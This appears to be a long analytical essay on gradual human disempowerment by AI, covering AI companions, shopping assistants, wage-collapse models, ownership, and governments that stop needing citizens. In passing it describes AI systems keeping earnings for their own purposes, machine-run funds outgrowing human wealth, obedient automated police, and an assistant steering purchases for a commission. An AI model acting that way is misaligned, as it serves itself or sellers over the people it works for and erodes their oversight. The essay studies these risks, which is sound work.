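Some people want company from an assistant more than they want help. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 4,150 conversations that showed moderate or severe emotional attachment. Users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Users in one group of severe cases gave the AI a name and an anniversary, and kept files of shared memories so that it would remain the same partner in the next conversation. More than half of that group said the relationship was real, not role-play.

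People can come to have an AI partner by the same small steps as with shopping. The paper cites an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, several of whom had first used the AI for practical tasks. It also cites two randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

Emotional attachment makes an AI companion harder to leave. Someone who dislikes a shopping assistant can quickly switch to another, but someone who loves a companion may put up with a higher price or worse treatment to keep it. That person would be dependent even without having lost any skills. However, loneliness may come before the attachment. In one study, about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance on the AI came from people whose human support had collapsed. The study's data don't show whether the AI had replaced that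 support or was all they had left.

### From single users to society

One person sending a message he regrets does not change who runs the world, but *Who's in Charge?* suggests how such cases could matter more widely. If workers first compete with teams of people and AI assistants, and those teams are faster but their output reflects their members' values less well, the teams would still win the work. More and more of the economy and culture would then drift away from what people want, even though a person had approved every piece of work.

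The effects could also build up within one person's life. Someone who ends a friendship because an assistant called the friend toxic has one fewer person to talk to when making the next decision.

The study's figures give limited support to the idea that competition leads to disempowerment. Competition is strong in paid technical work such as programming, where the measured potential for disempowerment was lowest. The potential was highest in romance and family life, where competition does not push people to let machines write their messages. Conversations about society and culture fell in between, at about 5 per cent, so the idea may fit journalism or politics better than engineering. The researchers also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Clear-headed people could still lose their influence if machines did all the work.

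### When assistants do the shopping

Households can also have influence through their spending. Moravec relied on choosy customers to discipline automated companies, and he expected their varied tastes to shape how robots developed. This works only if their purchases reflect those tastes.

Suppose that 700 of a town's 1,000 households prefer the local bakery's bread and 300 prefer a factory loaf. Then 800 of the households, with the same mix of tastes, leave the choice to an assistant. If the assistant correctly identifies each household's favourite nine times out of ten and otherwise buys the other loaf, the bakery sells to 668 households instead of 700, a drop the baker would hardly notice. But if the assistant always buys the factory loaf, perhaps because the factory pays a commission, the bakery keeps only 140 customers and probably closes. Those 140 households would then lose their preferred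 bread too, even though they still chose for themselves.

How much people delegate therefore matters less than how well the assistant follows their wishes. People also make mistakes when they shop, but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out across a town. A few assistants serving most households could all make the same mistake at once. The households might not complain, because a family that has eaten the factory loaf for three years may have forgotten that it liked the other one better.

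Assistants could equally make customers more powerful. When Woodward bought a charger, Gemini asked him about wattage and colour, compared the options and found a discount code worth $10. A good assistant could read every contract and switch suppliers the day a better offer appeared. Firms that profit from tired or inattentive customers would then have to improve. One weakness in Moravec's scheme was that firms could manipulate people. Assistants might make that harder, though firms would then have a strong incentive to manipulate the assistants instead.

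Who pays for the assistant matters, then. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Its announcement promises that Muse does not share people's conversations with the company's ad systems (also reported in Constantin (2026), *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). This protects privacy, but to protect consumer demand, people would also need to know that sellers could not pay to have the assistant favor their products, and outsiders would need to be able to check.

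### Whether delegation frees people

Companies that sell assistants say that delegation gives people more control over their lives. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises users more time and attention for the things they care about, and Meta makes nearly the same promise. Huamani's *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced dots in September 2026, he also said there were "some parts of life that we cannot and should not automate".

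The companies have an interest in saying this, but it is often true. People don't become less free when they no longer have to wait on hold. *Who's in Charge?* similarly accepts that a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered, and that deferring to an adviser doesn't always disempower people. The researchers think losing a skill matters when people needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what they care about or to act on it.

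By that standard, who writes to an estranged brother matters much more than who books the dentist. How much a chore matters can also depend on how the machine does it. Woodward learned from his assistant why his electricity bill was high, so he could decide whether a warm house at four o'clock was worth the money. If the assistant had changed the heat pump's settings without telling him, he would have saved the same amount but known less about his home. That might have suited him, as long as he could still find out and change the settings back.

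Asking people whether they are satisfied won't separate the two cases, because users in the study gave good ratings to conversations that may have misled them. Researchers could learn more from a year-long trial. They could ask families what they want more time for, give half of them an assistant, and then see how both groups spent their time. They could also take the assistant away for a month to see whether the families could still manage their money and explain the choices it had made for them. If a family did well on the first test and badly on the second, the assistant would have given it the free time it wanted but also made it dependent.

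## Who earns and who owns when machines do the work

Households can influence companies through their spending only while they have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), start from two American figures: workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of all spending. On this view, the economy serves people largely because they earn wages and spend them on the things they want.

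Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, warehouse workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, so none of them has to care whether the customer gets it. She can afford it because somebody pays her for her own work. If machines did all these jobs, including hers, coffee might be cheaper to produce, but the money would go to whoever owned the machines and she might have none. Machines could also staff an industry that people refused to work in on principle.

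Current rules and people's expectations could both speed up automation. An employer has to pay social security contributions for a clerk and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, but has few such obligations for an AI agent. People who expect machines to take over an occupation have less reason to spend years training for it, which leaves firms with fewer good applicants and another reason to automate.

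Earlier machines did not have this effect for long. Freeman (2018) recalls in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* that the national commission on automation President Johnson appointed in the 1960s finished its work just as the job market boomed. Anyone who expects a different result this time has to explain why wages would stop rising with output.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

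In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, wages can rise for years and then collapse before machines can do all work.

They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine would need for each, from adding up a column of numbers, which needs very little, to walking over rough ground, which needs a lot. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a frontier that moves up the ranking as computers improve. The tasks complement each other, so speeding up some helps less and less if the others lag behind. A single household, standing in for the whole population, does all the human work, owns all the machines, and saves part of its income to build more.

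Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where their work becomes the bottleneck. But as machines take over more tasks, the remaining ones eventually need fewer workers than there are, and some people go back to tasks that machines can also do. Nobody doing those tasks can earn more than a machine would cost to do the same work. Since workers can switch tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level.

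Wages fall to their lowest level when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches *K* / (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labour, in units that can do equal amounts of work. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there are ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, so that share is ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. Wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent, returning to their starting level while people still have to do one task in eleven.

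With a hundred units of machinery per unit of labour, wages would reach their lowest point only when 99 per cent of tasks were automated. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation, which makes human work less scarce, proceeds relative to investment, which makes it scarcer. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios for the relative pace of the two.

| Scenario | How quickly machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
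|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but some always remain | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

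The periods of 5 and 20 years come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive. They illustrate the model rather than test it. After the collapse in the baseline scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year, so a government that watched only growth would think things were going extremely well.

Whether the collapse happens depends mostly on whether machines remain unable to do some essential tasks. If they do, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects workers to move into those tasks and earn high pay, because human work would be scarce there. Korinek and Suh add that a society could deliberately reserve tasks for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would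 lose a growing fraction of its output.

Freeman gives another reason to expect people to keep working. By the principle of comparative advantage, firms hire people for whatever they do at the lowest relative cost, even if robots are better at every job. A robot busy designing bridges is not free to sweep floors. This is a good reply to predictions that there will be no jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that jobs will pay enough to live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, warns that wages could fall below subsistence if AI workers multiplied faster than the factories and infrastructure they work with.

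Korinek and Suh's main model has a single household that owns every machine, so the household gets richer even as its wages collapse. This is a serious limitation because the model describes what would happen to wages but leaves out people who have nothing else to live on.

### What has happened to pay and jobs so far

American workers now receive a smaller share of what they produce than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, puts the labour share at 52.7 per cent for the third quarter of 2026. This figure covers only non-farm businesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy.

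Over the year to that quarter, workers' hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes a model in which AI also raises wages, but raises output more. Under its baseline assumptions, expanding AI capital by 10 per cent lowers a labour share of 53 per cent by about half a percentage point.

But AI probably did not cause most of the decline. The labour share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), so more than half of the fall came long before AI agents were available. The economist Gregory Daco thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at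 a record low*).

In a direct estimate from 2025, cited by *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), Minniti and colleagues calculated that AI may have cut the labour share by only 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from a baseline of 52 per cent. Even an effect several times as large would explain little of an eleven-point fall. However, the estimate predates the agents that firms began using in 2026.

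Recent employment figures are harder to interpret. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, and in November the number of jobs fell. Mutikani (2026) suggests in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the surge in productivity could explain the weak hiring. But quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and economists dismissed the November fall as a blip.

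Employers may also have hired few people because few new people were looking for work. In a February speech, Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that job creation had been near zero over the previous year, but so had labour force growth. Unemployment was close to its normal long-run level. Barr still took the risk seriously. In *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*, Gioino (2026) reports that one of the futures Barr described had a large population of "unemployable" workers.

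The effect of industrial robots on employment can vary a lot between countries. According to Freeman's summary, each additional robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in the areas that used them. A comparable German study found no clear effect on total employment, because firms kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones. This drop in hiring resembles the recent fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. If the pattern continues, a trade could shrink for decades with few layoffs, because firms would not replace the workers who retired.

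### Poverty in a rich economy

Falling wages don't have to make anyone poor if output rises enough. If an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, wages fall from 60 to 50 and income from ownership rises from 40 to 950. The last column of the table shows what happens if the government takes a tenth of that ownership income and gives it to people who live on wages.

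| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, with a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Tax revenue paid to wage earners | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Total income of wage earners | 60 | 50 | 145 |
| Income that owners keep | 40 | 950 | 855 |

With the tax, wage earners have more than twice their original income, and owners have more than twenty times theirs. A tax of just over 1 per cent would be enough to replace the lost wages. This economy would produce plenty, so if people went hungry, the cause would be how it was distributed.

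To keep their *share* of income where it was, wage earners would need 600 of the 1,000 units, which would take a tax of about 58 per cent on income from ownership. Preventing absolute disempowerment would therefore be much cheaper than preventing relative disempowerment. A government might manage the first and never attempt the second, and most voters might be content, since they would be richer than their parents.

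### Lifelong pensions and stock trusts

Moravec saw in 1993 that automated industries could run out of customers. He imagined an economy in which people earned their living by entertaining and serving each other while robots did the farming and manufacturing. People would have to buy food from the robot industries, which would buy nothing from them in return. Money would pile up in the industries until, at the extreme, robots filled warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

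Moravec then pointed out that this story leaves out the shareholders. A firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but under present law its "owners remain unless they sell out". They would keep collecting dividends and could spend them on other people's services, as feudal lords supported tailors and musicians. He doubted that this would last in a democracy. He thought the majority would refuse to be ruled by people who had inherited their shares and never worked, and would vote to change the system.

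His solution was a tax-funded pension for everyone, which would grow out of the American social security system. That system already pays retired people with money from workers, and the government would gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He insisted on the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

Moravec also reports an earlier proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that would own the automated industries. Most people would live off the income, and anyone who squandered their stock could work for somebody else.

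A pension and a shareholding could pay citizens the same amount but would fail in different ways. Voters would have to defend the pension at every election, whereas courts protect shares as property, and shares may also carry a vote in how a company is run. But citizens can sell shares, and if enough of them sold after a bad year, a few people would again own most of the shares. A trust that paid dividends but barred people from selling their stake would prevent this.

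Freeman wants governments to start spreading ownership now, through employee shareholding, pension funds and state investment funds, because firms still need workers' cooperation to install the machines. But employee ownership plans levelled off at about 10 per cent of American private-sector jobs, and pension funds' share of company stock stopped growing well short of what their advocates had expected.

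Ordinary savers may also be unable to buy the assets that matter most. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, observed that an American could not hold the AI company xAI directly in a retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could invest in it. They conclude that once machines do all the work, a steeply progressive global tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to a country without one.

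In a country with no large AI companies, the profits may also go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where companies with the power to set high prices collect a quarter of output. If the government leaves this income untaxed, foreigners come to own about 80 per cent of the country's capital. A digital levy combined with a withholding tax holds their share to a little over 40 per cent. A government could collect enough revenue each year to pay pensions and still not notice that its citizens were losing ownership of the economy that funded those pensions.

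### Competition for land and energy

Even a generous pension might not buy enough if machines competed with people for land and energy. Moravec raised this danger in a later book, *Robot*, which Joy quotes. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who couldn't afford necessities would die out, as most of South America's marsupials did after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. But Moravec thought governments could delay this by using taxes to support people in style, perhaps for a long time.

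Korinek and Suh's model supports part of this warning. Wages fare worse when the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years human work is no longer scarcer than machinery. The fixed resource holds back investment, so automation always outpaces it eventually.

They assume that the owners of the fixed resource receive 10 per cent of output. In the tenfold expansion above, that payment would rise from 10 to 100 for the same amount of land. Suppose that wage earners originally spent 8 of their 60 units on land for their homes and food. Keeping the same land would now cost them 80, more than their entire wages of 50. With the tax, they could pay the 80 and have 65 left, compared with 52 before automation. That gain is much smaller than the rise in their income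 from 60 to 145 suggests.

A pension indexed only to the price of manufactured goods would therefore protect people poorly, since those goods might become very cheap while rents soared. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people who have endless entertainment and excellent drugs but struggle to afford basic goods. They also suggest that firms might stop maintaining supply chains that people need because machines had become more profitable customers.

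Owning scarce things would protect people better than owning robot factories. A family with its own house and fields doesn't lose them when land becomes expensive, as long as it can pay any tax on them and isn't forced to sell. Similarly, a trust that held land, mines and power stations would earn more when its members' bills went up.

### Whether owners would stay in charge

People already own nearly everything, which is the simplest reason to think they would keep control of an automated economy. The machines would work, and their owners would collect the profits and appoint the directors. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out one version of this argument. If everybody had an equally good AI adviser, everybody would earn the same return, and the distribution of wealth would stop changing. This would be bad for people who started with nothing, but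 humans as a group would keep their share.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people would lose power even if everyone respected the law and nobody used force. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and new industries needed huge investments that only the rich could make. Yet within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy had become a minor force.

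Part of his explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Landowners understood farms, but the highest returns came from factories and railways, and new firms that started small captured most of the growth. Landowners could not have solved the problem by buying a share of everything, because nobody can invest in every new company. Even today, an index fund holds established firms and misses most start-ups.

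Millidge also argues that owners cannot keep all the wealth that others create with their capital. A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it. He could not have known what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the gain. Millidge expects that AI agents, if they could hold money, would build up savings in the same way, because they would know more about new businesses than their human investors do.

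Even small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners lost 1 per cent of their share of the economy in every round of investment, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lost 50 per cent a round, which Millidge considers closer to what incumbents usually lose, they would have less than 1 per cent left after seven. Fast growth would shorten the rounds.

This calculation assumes that none of the machines' share returns to people. If taxes returned 5 per cent of it to people in each round, while people lost 1 per cent of theirs, the human share would settle at about 83 per cent instead of falling towards zero. Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks governments would probably pass a good deal of the surplus on to people.

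Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the precedent in Millidge's essay. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this average leaves out the many families that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Both sides may be right, since a family can keep its fortune and lose its hold on the state. That would be relative disempowerment, and Millidge thinks people might enjoy "incredible richness and abundance" while it happened.

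Another reader raises a more damaging objection. Industrialists got rich at the aristocrats' expense because they worked for themselves. If people knew how to build AI that was fully devoted to its owners, an aristocrat with a tenth of the capital would in effect also command a tenth of the industrialists and a tenth of the workers. The AI's greater knowledge would then benefit its owner. Millidge's argument about lost wealth therefore works only if some AI systems keep what they earn for their own purposes. He accepts that there is little direct economic reason to build such systems, but expects them to arise through mistakes, malice, or firms gradually giving their agents more autonomy.

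### Funds that outgrow their owners

Suppose some AI systems do keep what they earn. Funds under machine control start with 1 per cent of all wealth and human owners with 99 per cent, and human wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. If the funds grow by 15 per cent a year, they match human wealth after about 103 years, when 99 × 1.10^*t* = 1.15^*t*. If they grow by 40 per cent a year, they match it after about 19 years.

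In the slow case, the machines' funds could outgrow human owners' wealth without earning higher returns. Both might earn 15 per cent, but the owners might spend a third of it on houses, holidays and their children, while the funds reinvested everything. The argument that equal advisers would freeze the distribution of wealth is therefore incomplete, because people have to spend some of their returns on living. Growth of 40 per cent is a much stronger assumption, since the funds would need investments that people could not find or could not buy.

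By the time the funds caught up, human wealth would have grown about sixfold in the fast case, so human owners would not feel poor. Nor would they in the slow case, where their wealth would have grown more than 18,000-fold, although no economy has ever grown by 10 per cent a year for a century.

This could happen only under certain legal conditions. The funds would have to hold their wealth through companies or trusts in which no person had a right to the money. Bayern's company without members might qualify, if courts accepted it. The funds would also have to be free to reinvest their profits indefinitely. An annual wealth tax of a little over 4 per cent would cancel out the advantage of 15 per cent growth, while a tax of about 21 per cent would be needed to cancel out that of 40 per cent growth. Courts would also have to enforce the funds' contracts and property claims against people. Moravec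 noted that the law lets corporations own property but gives them no right to life, so a state could dissolve such a fund.

One story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how a legislature might grant all of this for appealing reasons. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons with their own unions. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do nearly all valuable work and become the world's main consumers. People end up a minority of both customers and voters. The story depends on laws that no country has passed, and a legislature that noticed the danger could refuse to pass them.

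Machines could gain control of wealth without any of these laws if people stopped managing what they owned. Millidge points out that shareholders already have little practical control over companies. Managers know far more about the business, and an investor with small stakes in hundreds of firms has no reason to study any one of them. A retired teacher whose pension fund let an AI system choose its investments and cast its votes would still own her share of the fund's holdings. She could move her money if she disliked the system's decisions, but she would first have to find out what they were and then find a fund that made different ones.

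## Why governments might stop needing their citizens

Most plans for protecting people who lose their wages rely on a government to tax the machines' owners and give those people the money. But a government might have less reason to do this once machines generated its tax revenue and did its office work and policing. This is step 6 of the argument, and it starts from a claim about why states treat their citizens as well as they do.

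### What states have needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues take this claim from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for work, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. States also need much voluntary cooperation because they can't put an inspector in every shop, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

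*The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) describes a bargain through which such needs can produce lasting rights. Suppose a king wants to tax merchants who could hide their goods or ship them abroad. He promises to spend the money on harbours, but they have no reason to trust him once he has it. If he accepts a parliament that can refuse next year's tax, his promise becomes believable and the merchants pay. A king who owns a silver mine can raise money without the merchants, so he doesn't have to make this bargain.

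But being needed is not enough to give people leverage. Slave owners needed their slaves' work but could force them to do it, so they gave them no rights. The merchants had leverage because they could withhold something the king wanted. Whether step 6 is right therefore depends on what citizens could still withhold from a state that ran largely on machines.

### What citizens could still withhold

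Taxes on work would shrink if wages collapsed. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, the limit is about 46 per cent of national income. If workers receive only 5 per cent, the limit is just under 5 per cent, too little to pay for a modern state.

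The government might still be rich. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI could enlarge the tax base enough for governments to collect more without raising rates, and to fund better public services. This is compatible with step 6, which is about who pays taxes, not how much governments collect. At present, however, the American AI boom contributes little public revenue and benefits from preferential tax rules, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026).

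A government funded by taxes on AI companies would still have to bargain, but mainly with those companies. They could threaten to move their profits or computers abroad, whereas an oil field cannot be moved. By the same reasoning as for the king and the merchants, the companies would then be the ones to win binding promises. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract automated industries with lower taxes, because those industries would no longer need a trained population. He thought this would help those countries catch up, but it would also remove one of their reasons to train people.

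Strikes would lose much of their force too. A month-long general strike reduces a year's output by very roughly 5 per cent if pay makes up 60 per cent of national income, but by about 0.4 per cent if pay makes up 5 per cent. Workers in the few essential jobs that machines could not do would have more power than this suggests, but most people would not have such a job.

Officials can also obstruct a government by delaying an order, leaking it or refusing to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the government managed to control them, would not take bribes, build up their own power or resist orders out of conscience. This would often be an improvement, since a builder could get a permit in a minute without paying a bribe. But no clerk would obstruct a minister who wanted to deny permits to his opponents.

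The most serious change would be in the police and the army. A government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and the communities they come from, because soldiers can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A soldier can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Obedient machines would remove both restraints, and with good enough surveillance they might stop a protest before it formed. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate their forces, partly for fear of falling behind rival states.

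No state is close to doing without its people in all these ways. The closest existing cases are states that rely on oil revenue, and writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from them.

### Two readings of the oil states

Moravec found the oil states encouraging. In 1993 he wrote that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spread their new wealth broadly among their citizens within a generation. Citizens had free health care and education, and many had undemanding government jobs or lived on welfare. Literacy and life expectancy were among the highest in the world, and most people seemed "happy to simply live their lives". He concluded that people could live well on unearned income, as he expected everyone to do once robots did the work.

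In his comparison, "oil-bought foreign labor plays the role of total automation". But those workers were people, and they did not share in the wealth as citizens did. The Gulf states show that a government may look after people whose work it doesn't need, but also that how well it treats people can depend heavily on whether it counts them as citizens.

Irwin and colleagues cite oil states as a warning. They write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, and that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. This is hard to believe of Oman, at least, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32.

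Those figures come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes at length. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Yet child mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

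Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference depended on whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. An oil-rich ruler wants to stay in power and otherwise keeps as much money as he can, so he builds a welfare state mainly when he needs one to prevent a revolt. If they are right, Oman is less reassuring than it looks, because its people got hospitals by being a threat to the government, and automated police would reduce that threat.

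Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the *intelligence curse*. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would get no return on educating, employing or supporting people, so they would stop investing in them. Drago and Laine think a preference for human workers may not protect jobs, because the people who want a human are not always the ones who pay. Parents may well prefer a human teacher for their children, but a state that no longer needs educated workers has little reason to fund the school.

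They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare his people for other work, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do. AI, by contrast, would keep improving. Oil states also need people to run their ministries and armies, but AI might eventually run those too.

The argument assumes that governments care only about revenue and staying in power. That may fairly describe Equatorial Guinea's government, but it fits elected governments less well, because they have to please voters to stay in power.

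### Whether oil causes autocracy or prolongs it

Many oil states are autocracies, but oil may not be the cause. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that resource wealth holds back democracy. Most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they followed became more democratic over time.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. The 53 countries had indeed become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Treating the long period as a whole also hid a change. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became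 democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

It therefore seems to matter whether the government itself gets the money. By analogy, a country full of profitable AI companies would not be a rentier state unless those companies' taxes replaced everyone else's, which is roughly what most plans for sharing the gains from AI would require.

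Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Autocracies that depended more on natural resources were less likely to become democratic, and the effect accumulated over the years. In democracies, greater dependence had no appreciable effect on whether democracy survived. Some earlier studies disagree, but on this evidence oil prolongs autocracy more than it causes it. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States already had governments that answered to voters when they found large oil reserves, so their citizens could watch how the money was spent.

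Norway is the most hopeful case. Drago and Laine note that its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per Norwegian. They would see it as a sign of the intelligence curse if states' revenue came to resemble that of resource-dependent countries. But they count Norway among those countries, so the same sign would also appear in a well-run democracy.

Norway is only a partial test, though, because its government still needs Norwegians as taxpayers, nurses, officials and soldiers. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, so Norway's democracy has survived only a somewhat smaller need for its citizens' money. No democracy has yet had to survive under a government that could do without its citizens' money, work and military service.

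Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. After 15 years, their scores on a democracy index had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive, as one would expect if oil money had been helping rulers resist their citizens.

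Other events could have coincided with the peaks, and even afterwards the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. But if the explanation is right, it is bad news for people in autocracies that come to rely on AI, because their rulers' new income would not run out as oil does.

### Whether the vote would be enough

Moravec relied on voters to protect the universal pension he proposed. He saw no precedent or motivation for giving robots the vote, and thought voting would be "one of the very few advantages humans retain".

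The vote of someone who has no job and lives on a public dividend counts as much as an engineer's. If nearly everyone lived on the dividend, a party that proposed to cut it would probably lose badly.

But somebody has to carry out an election result. If a president loses and refuses to leave, officials can ignore his orders and soldiers can stay in their barracks. If machines did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whether they obeyed the law or the president. If they obeyed only him, the country would resemble the future Kaczynski described, in which a small elite rules.

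Kulveit and colleagues add that public support would give the state leverage over its citizens. A government that paid everyone's income could threaten to stop paying. The support would protect people from the labour market, but it would also make them more dependent on a state that needed them less and less.

Elections could also continue while deciding less. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an outcome in which people still vote but AI makes the real decisions. In the paper's simulations, people lose the ability to challenge those decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are formal procedures for doing so. These figures follow from assumptions Sahoo built into the model, so they illustrate the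 worry but give little evidence for it.

However, some groups already have rights without much economic power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They are not a very good counterexample, because they vote in large numbers, many own property, and younger voters expect to grow old. Children cannot vote or strike, but states educate them and forbid most employers from hiring them. Tilly's argument can explain the schooling, since children grow up to be workers and taxpayers.

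The idea that governments treat citizens well because they need their work does not easily explain the gains made by disabled people who cannot work. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed the state of Virginia to sterilise a young woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". In 1990 Congress banned discrimination against disabled people in employment, public services and much of daily life. Between those dates, disabled people had organised and many other Americans had changed their minds about how to treat them, but disabled people had not become essential to the economy.

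A group's rights can therefore grow a great deal for reasons other than its usefulness. This counts against any version of step 6 that assumes governments look after people only because they need them. The 1927 ruling shows how badly a state can treat people when opinion is against them and they have no other protection.

These groups also get help from people who have leverage. A disabled child's parents work, pay taxes and can put pressure on politicians. If machines did nearly all the work, most parents would lose that leverage too. Whoever still held power would presumably care about their own families, but they might not care as much about a stranger's. So far, people without economic power have kept their rights in societies where most other people had some economic power.

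### Taxing AI before governments lose interest

If governments may lose interest in their citizens later, citizens have a reason to secure a share of the money from AI now. Irwin and colleagues argue for a *token tax* on this basis. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to the bill. At 10 per cent, a company that sold a dollar's worth of tokens would owe ten cents to the country where the customer used them. A country with no AI companies of its own could therefore still collect the tax.

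AI companies would have an incentive to under-report their sales. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the reported tokens against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea they borrow from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had produced its output. They acknowledge that only these inspections would work today. A firm that ran an open model on its own computers might escape the tax altogether.

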